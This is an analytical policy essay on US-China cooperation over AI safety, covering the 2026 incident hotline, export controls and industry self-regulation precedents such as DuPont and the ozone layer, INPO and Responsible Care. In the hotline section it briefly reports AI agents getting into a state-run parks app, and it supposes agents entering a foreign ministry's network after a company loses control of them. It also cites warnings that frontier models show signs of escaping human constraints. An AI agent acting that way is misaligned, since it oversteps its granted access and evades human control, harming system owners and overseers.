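In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments through a domestic industry alliance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described them in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these don't include a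 promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot contain. They resemble the commitments American companies made to the White House in 2023, though no American company negotiated them with the Chinese companies.

### The incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments have achieved more than the companies, but still not much. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other about AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not part of the talks. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026),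 called the exchanges candid and constructive.

Both governments announced the channel within a week, during and just after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical and also announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. But the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese one calls it AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference in name matters little, but the two governments evidently describe even a simple agreement differently.

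The hotline could matter a great deal in some emergencies. Parrack lists several incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents got into a parks app run by an Australian state. If American agents entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the United States was attacking. A call explaining that a company had lost control of its agents could prevent retaliation if the officials believed it, but they might not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

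Some basic details were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they have to use the channel in a real emergency.

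The channel also depends on companies, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. OpenAI recognized the Hugging Face attack days after its victim did, and US officials thought Anthropic was slow to report its own incidents.

### What China said in November

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear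 in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked that the two countries coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition is at odds with the usual assumption in American debates about pacing that China will be the one to refuse common rules.

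Xi gave up little by saying this, though. A country that is behind benefits if the leading country slows down, and no Chinese developer is known to have delayed a model in response to its government's warnings. A stronger sign of commitment would be a Chinese company accepting outside testing of an unreleased model, or a Chinese regulator blocking one because humans might lose control of it.

At the meeting, the leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than the understanding between President Biden and Xi in November 2024,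 which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from approving every strike to briefly checking a screen while a system chooses many targets.

Set against Amodei's three levels, the two governments had got about this far by early December:

| Level of agreement | Progress between the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | No ban on AI-made biological weapons. By Bessent's account, an understanding about humans in military decisions |
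| Common testing before release | A plan to exchange good practice in testing advanced models |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | None |

The testing entry comes from a speech Bessent gave nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two countries that want a common test must first learn each other's testing methods, though exchanging methods does not oblige either to use them.

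### Asking for cooperation while withholding chips

In the essay where he called for cooperation with China, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell the country powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling. Anthropic had been arguing for such controls for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released impressive models in early 2025, Amodei said the releases made controls "even more existentially important", as quoted by ChinaTalk, while some people took the models as proof that the controls had failed.

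This is consistent with Amodei's own arithmetic. Export controls that keep China behind increase L, the amount of time that democracies can spend on safety without China's consent. They also give the United States something to offer in a later negotiation. But in his November essay, Amodei still proposes to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so for now he is not offering to trade them.

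Chinese officials reacted angrily to the September essay. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post like White House policy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

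The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers, whom Stan also quotes. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

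A state newspaper chose these experts, so their views are poor evidence of what Chinese researchers in general think. But Xiang's objection is a good one, and people outside the Chinese state share it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing power. The three experts objected to Amodei's terms, not to the idea that advanced AI is dangerous. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also recently called for a faster response to AI's security risks.

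Chip controls could also push China to act sooner. Bauschard cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window". A government that cannot buy the chips it wants also has good reason to expect its rival to race, and in Carlsmith's stag hunt that expectation is enough to make it race too.

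So far, however, controls have not prevented modest agreements. China accepted the hotline less than two weeks after denouncing Amodei's essay. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reported, but the leaders still agreed on minimum guardrails. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new restrictions could test the détente.

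The US and China can share a warning about runaway agents while competing over chips, because the warning does not change who is ahead. A limit on the speed of AI development would probably conflict with that competition much more, because it would preserve the gap that export controls help to create. Export controls may also weaken a future agreement by encouraging China to make its own chips. Carlsmith counts the narrow supply chain for AI chips as a source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain development. If China learns to make its own, that leverage disappears, and foreign inspectors lose one of the best ways of knowing how many chips it has.

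### What a private company can add

AI Impacts, a research group, asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could not arrange a pause themselves. It concedes that they would need the leader of China, among others, but asks, "none of the CEOs have his phone number?" The question is reasonable, since Musk has met senior Chinese officials and executives of several US companies have met Xi.

Reaching him would not be enough. China most obviously wants chips in exchange for restraint, and the US government decides who may buy them. No chief executive can promise that other American companies will slow down, let alone the American military. The Logan Act of 1799 also forbids unauthorized citizens to negotiate with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States. No court has ever convicted anyone under it, but a company that the Pentagon already considers a supply-chain risk would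 still have reason to be careful.

Anthropic is an especially unlikely go-between. It has lobbied for the controls, and it refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, a policy that Chhabra said no other frontier company had adopted. Anthropic would have to make an exception to this policy before a company such as Alibaba could join it in an exchange of tests like the one it took part in in 2025. It could still test Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and publish its results and methods, which would be useful to Chinese developers without giving them access to Claude.

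American companies have so far influenced Washington's view of China more than they have influenced China itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A president who has heard this for years from the people who build the technology has little reason to offer China an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

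Companies that now want a slowdown could use the same access to ask instead for cooperation between the two governments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the governments to use their dialogue to discuss loss of control and begin talking explicitly about the pace of AI development. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends that they write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. Only governments can sign a treaty, but frontier companies have staff who could draft such guidelines and test the verification methods on their own training runs years before a treaty needed them.

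## Precedents from other industries

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000. These gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, supported the treaty. The protocol is probably the closest precedent for what Amodei wants, because a company helped bring its rivals and foreign governments under a common limit. Companies in the nuclear, chemical and software industries have also tried to get others to adopt safety rules, with very uneven results.

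### DuPont and the ozone layer

After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. It also spent years resisting regulation, lobbying for delay and warning of the economic cost. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company's interests changed in the twelve years after 1974.

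American consumers turned against aerosols, and federal agencies then moved to phase out most use of CFCs in them. US producers lost about 20% of the world market, while European companies went on selling. The American companies now had too many factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but they cost more, and customers would not switch while CFCs were legal. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

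British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. DuPont's scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer, and a company manager expected strict US rules unless the industry acted. That September, DuPont backed international limits. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large companies could make them. Buyers would hardly notice the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs (an illustrative figure), a substitute at ten times the price would add $9, or less than 2%.

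European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and at first they accepted only limits that left room for growth. But they too stood to gain from a market for substitutes. Governments enforced the Montreal Protocol through their own laws and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Two years later governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's decision with speeding up the industry's move away from CFCs and eventually helping the ozone layer to heal.

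People still disagree about DuPont's motives. CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007) reports that critics think the company fought regulation for more than a decade, while DuPont maintains that it was waiting for conclusive science. The substitutes eventually made more money than CFCs had. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe show that the company had understood the commercial case since 1986.

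For concerns about regulatory capture in AI, what governments did next matters more than DuPont's motives. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, but President George H. W. Bush brought the US deadline forward to 1995. Congress taxed the company's windfall profits and limited some of its substitutes, which also harmed the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and self-interested companies coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Governments should not reject a rule just because a company has an interest in it, but they should not let that company set the timetable.

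Critics of a US law on AI fear that it would hand the market to foreign companies, particularly Chinese ones. Roughly the same thing happened with CFCs after the US restricted their use in aerosols, but the loss also gave DuPont a reason to want rules that bound its foreign competitors. A US law might similarly lead American AI companies to lobby for a treaty, although DuPont's main foreign rivals, unlike Chinese AI companies, were in allied countries.

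Developing countries, whose use of CFCs was growing fast, refused to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. The industrialized countries set up a fund to help them and promised easier access to the new technology. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would have China accept restraint without access to advanced chips.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, hurt the share prices of electric utilities that had nothing to do with it. That year the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own safety. Its founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*, quoted in Barnett and King, 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*). No single company led the effort. A presidential commission had told the industry to set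 and police its own standards, and every US utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO.

INPO has no legal authority over its members. It inspects every plant, using teams that include staff from other utilities. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, said these inspections took place about every 17 months. Oil & Gas Journal later described visits of five to six weeks every two years.

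INPO's inspection reports are confidential, which probably makes plant staff more candid but leaves the public less informed. GAO found that over two years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, decided not to issue about twelve public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

INPO's ratings have consequences partly because they affect insurance. Slides published by the think tank CSIS list effects on premiums and coverage. US law also makes nuclear plants share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them, so the commentator Devanney says they effectively insure each other.

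Sharing costs does not by itself make companies careful. If five companies split a $10 billion loss equally, the company that caused it pays $2 billion instead of $10 billion, which weakens its reason to prevent the accident. But the other four also pay $2 billion each, which gives them a strong reason to inspect that company beforehand. The frontier AI companies have no such arrangement. A law that created one would need to include inspections, or it could make companies less careful.

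The other source of pressure is the regulator, the NRC, which shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on 31 March 1987. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says this was partly because control-room operators were not paying attention to their duties. The following January, INPO's president wrote to the plant's owner about its "serious performance problems". The owner's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the regulator, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The industry's own criticism seems to have helped remove him.

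*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safety often paid for itself. The government regulated the same plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Ellis, who used to run INPO, describes self-regulation in a set of slides as "not perfect and not sufficient".

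Of nine newcomers in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others, including Oklo, which Altman has supported, said they might join later. Meanwhile, the regulator plans fewer inspections, arguing that the industry's safety culture is strong. This is risky if the regulator is part of the reason for that strength.

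### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed chemical companies in general. The share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

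The practices specified what procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. Each company set its own targets and reported its own progress. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used a government register in which factories must report their toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members of the program, but they owned about a third of the plants.

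King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, which they judged by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting for each chemical. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated the emissions expected from a plant of a given size. A plant's score was its emissions minus that estimate, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. A firm counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

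Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter version, which adjusted for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect either way, but few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data from which to detect one. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the programme had caused none of it.

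In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized this study for not properly accounting for the kind of company that chooses to join. After correcting for this, they still found no average reduction in pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another method gave 0.66, or about 15% from the same starting point. Perhaps companies put more effort into preventing explosions than emissions because an explosion can destroy their own plant and make the news.

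King and Lenox suggested that such schemes need penalties from "informed outsiders". From 2005, the industry required third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents. King was more hopeful. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he cited later research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

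The results may have been disappointing because certifiers check whether a company follows its procedures, which does not necessarily reduce pollution if the procedures do not require reductions. The White House Accord's test of whether controls work as intended has the same flaw.

Responsible Care did help the industry with investors. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how the share prices of other chemical companies moved afterwards. Those companies' losses grew after Bhopal and shrank once Responsible Care existed. Investors apparently worried less about the rest of the industry, even though Responsible Care's members were not cleaning up any faster than other companies. A safety agreement can therefore relieve the pressure that produced it without removing the danger. AI companies that worry more about Congress than about the dangers of their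 own models could be satisfied with that result.

### Microsoft's appeal to governments

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians from cyberattacks by states. That April, Smith (2017) set out the plan's three parts: binding agreements between nations, an accord among technology companies to support them, and an independent organization to identify attackers. According to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, the main commitment for governments was to avoid attacks on the private sector or critical infrastructure.

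Companies acted first, in April 2018, when 34 of them signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments attack them. Apple, Google and Amazon did not sign, as Digital Trends' *Tech companies pledge to not help governments pull off cyberattacks* noted. It was unclear whether any signatory would have to change its existing policies, according to the World Economic Forum's *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018).

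No group of states has adopted the binding convention that Smith proposed in 2017. States had agreed on eleven voluntary norms at the United Nations in 2015, but their next round of talks collapsed in 2017. France launched the voluntary Paris Call on cybersecurity in November 2018, and many governments and companies joined it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year Seven Report* welcomed growing diplomatic interest and expressed hope that it would "begin to have a meaningful impact".

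Microsoft asked governments to give up a weapon they found useful and could easily deny using. The company had nothing to offer in return, and nobody could punish a state that refused. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a similar sacrifice, but a ban on AI-made biological weapons would not.

### How the frontier companies compare

| | CFCs | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Cyberattacks |
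|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Fewer than six large producers, and their governments | 26 utilities | About 1,500 firms, of which up to 160 joined | Every state with capable hackers |
| Blame for a rival's accident | Little, since the harm came from everyone's normal output | Strong | Strong | Little |
| Profit from complying | Yes, from dearer substitutes | Yes, from fewer shutdowns | Some, from less waste | None for states |
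| Inspection | Governments and production data | Frequent, by peers and the regulator | None by outsiders at first | None |
| Threat behind the rules | Stricter US regulation | Closure, or loss of insurance | New laws, which the programme may have helped to avert | None |
| Result | Phase-out | Fewer unexpected shutdowns | No faster fall in emissions, but perhaps fewer accidents | No treaty |

Four cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that shared blame alone is not enough, since the industry had plenty of it and still produced a weak programme.

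Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has only a few major companies, about five in the United States and several in China. But making CFC substitutes required hundreds of millions of dollars and rare engineering skill, whereas anyone can download an AI model a few months behind the best. An agreement among today's leaders could therefore lose its value sooner than DuPont's did, unless governments extended it to newcomers.

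AI companies share blame to some extent, since the attack on Hugging Face led to proposals to restrict the whole industry. But they also compete for the same customers, who can leave a careless developer for a careful one. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, and regulation limited competition between them, so one utility lost little by telling another about a faulty valve. Anthropic, by contrast, feared that rivals could use METR's evidence about its research.

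After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US presidential commission considered whether oil companies could copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* mentions three obstacles for the oil industry: its larger number of companies, its varied technology and its executives' fears for their trade secrets. Oil & Gas Journal adds antitrust law, which is less of a problem for regulated utilities. Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power does, but it shares the oil industry's problems with trade secrets and antitrust law.

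The comparison with DuPont is weakest on profit. CFCs were a mature product with thin margins, and a ban created a market for more profitable substitutes. AI models are still improving quickly, and no company charges much more for a model because it was developed slowly. Any money AI companies saved by slowing down together would also look like a cartel's profits. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that outsiders might have been equally suspicious of DuPont, because a cap on CFCs would have supported their price. A more promising substitute would be AI that has been tested by outsiders. Hospitals and banks might pay extra for it, particularly if insurers or regulators required the testing.

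Inspection is developing faster than the other conditions. METR's six staff at Anthropic have more continuous access than an INPO team that visits every two years. But INPO inspects every plant, and its judgements can raise a company's insurance costs or help end an executive's career. So far, an evaluator at an AI company can do little more than publish its findings after redactions.

AI companies face a real but unpredictable threat of regulation, as the sudden restrictions on models in the summer of 2026 showed. DuPont could plan factories around its expectation that regulation would become steadily stricter, but AI companies have no such forecast.

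AI also differs in what outsiders can measure. Governments could count tonnes of CFCs, and King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They warned that a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries, and AI is still one of them. California now requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. A national register of such incidents, covering companies inside and outside the Accord, would let researchers find out whether signatories behave any better than other companies.
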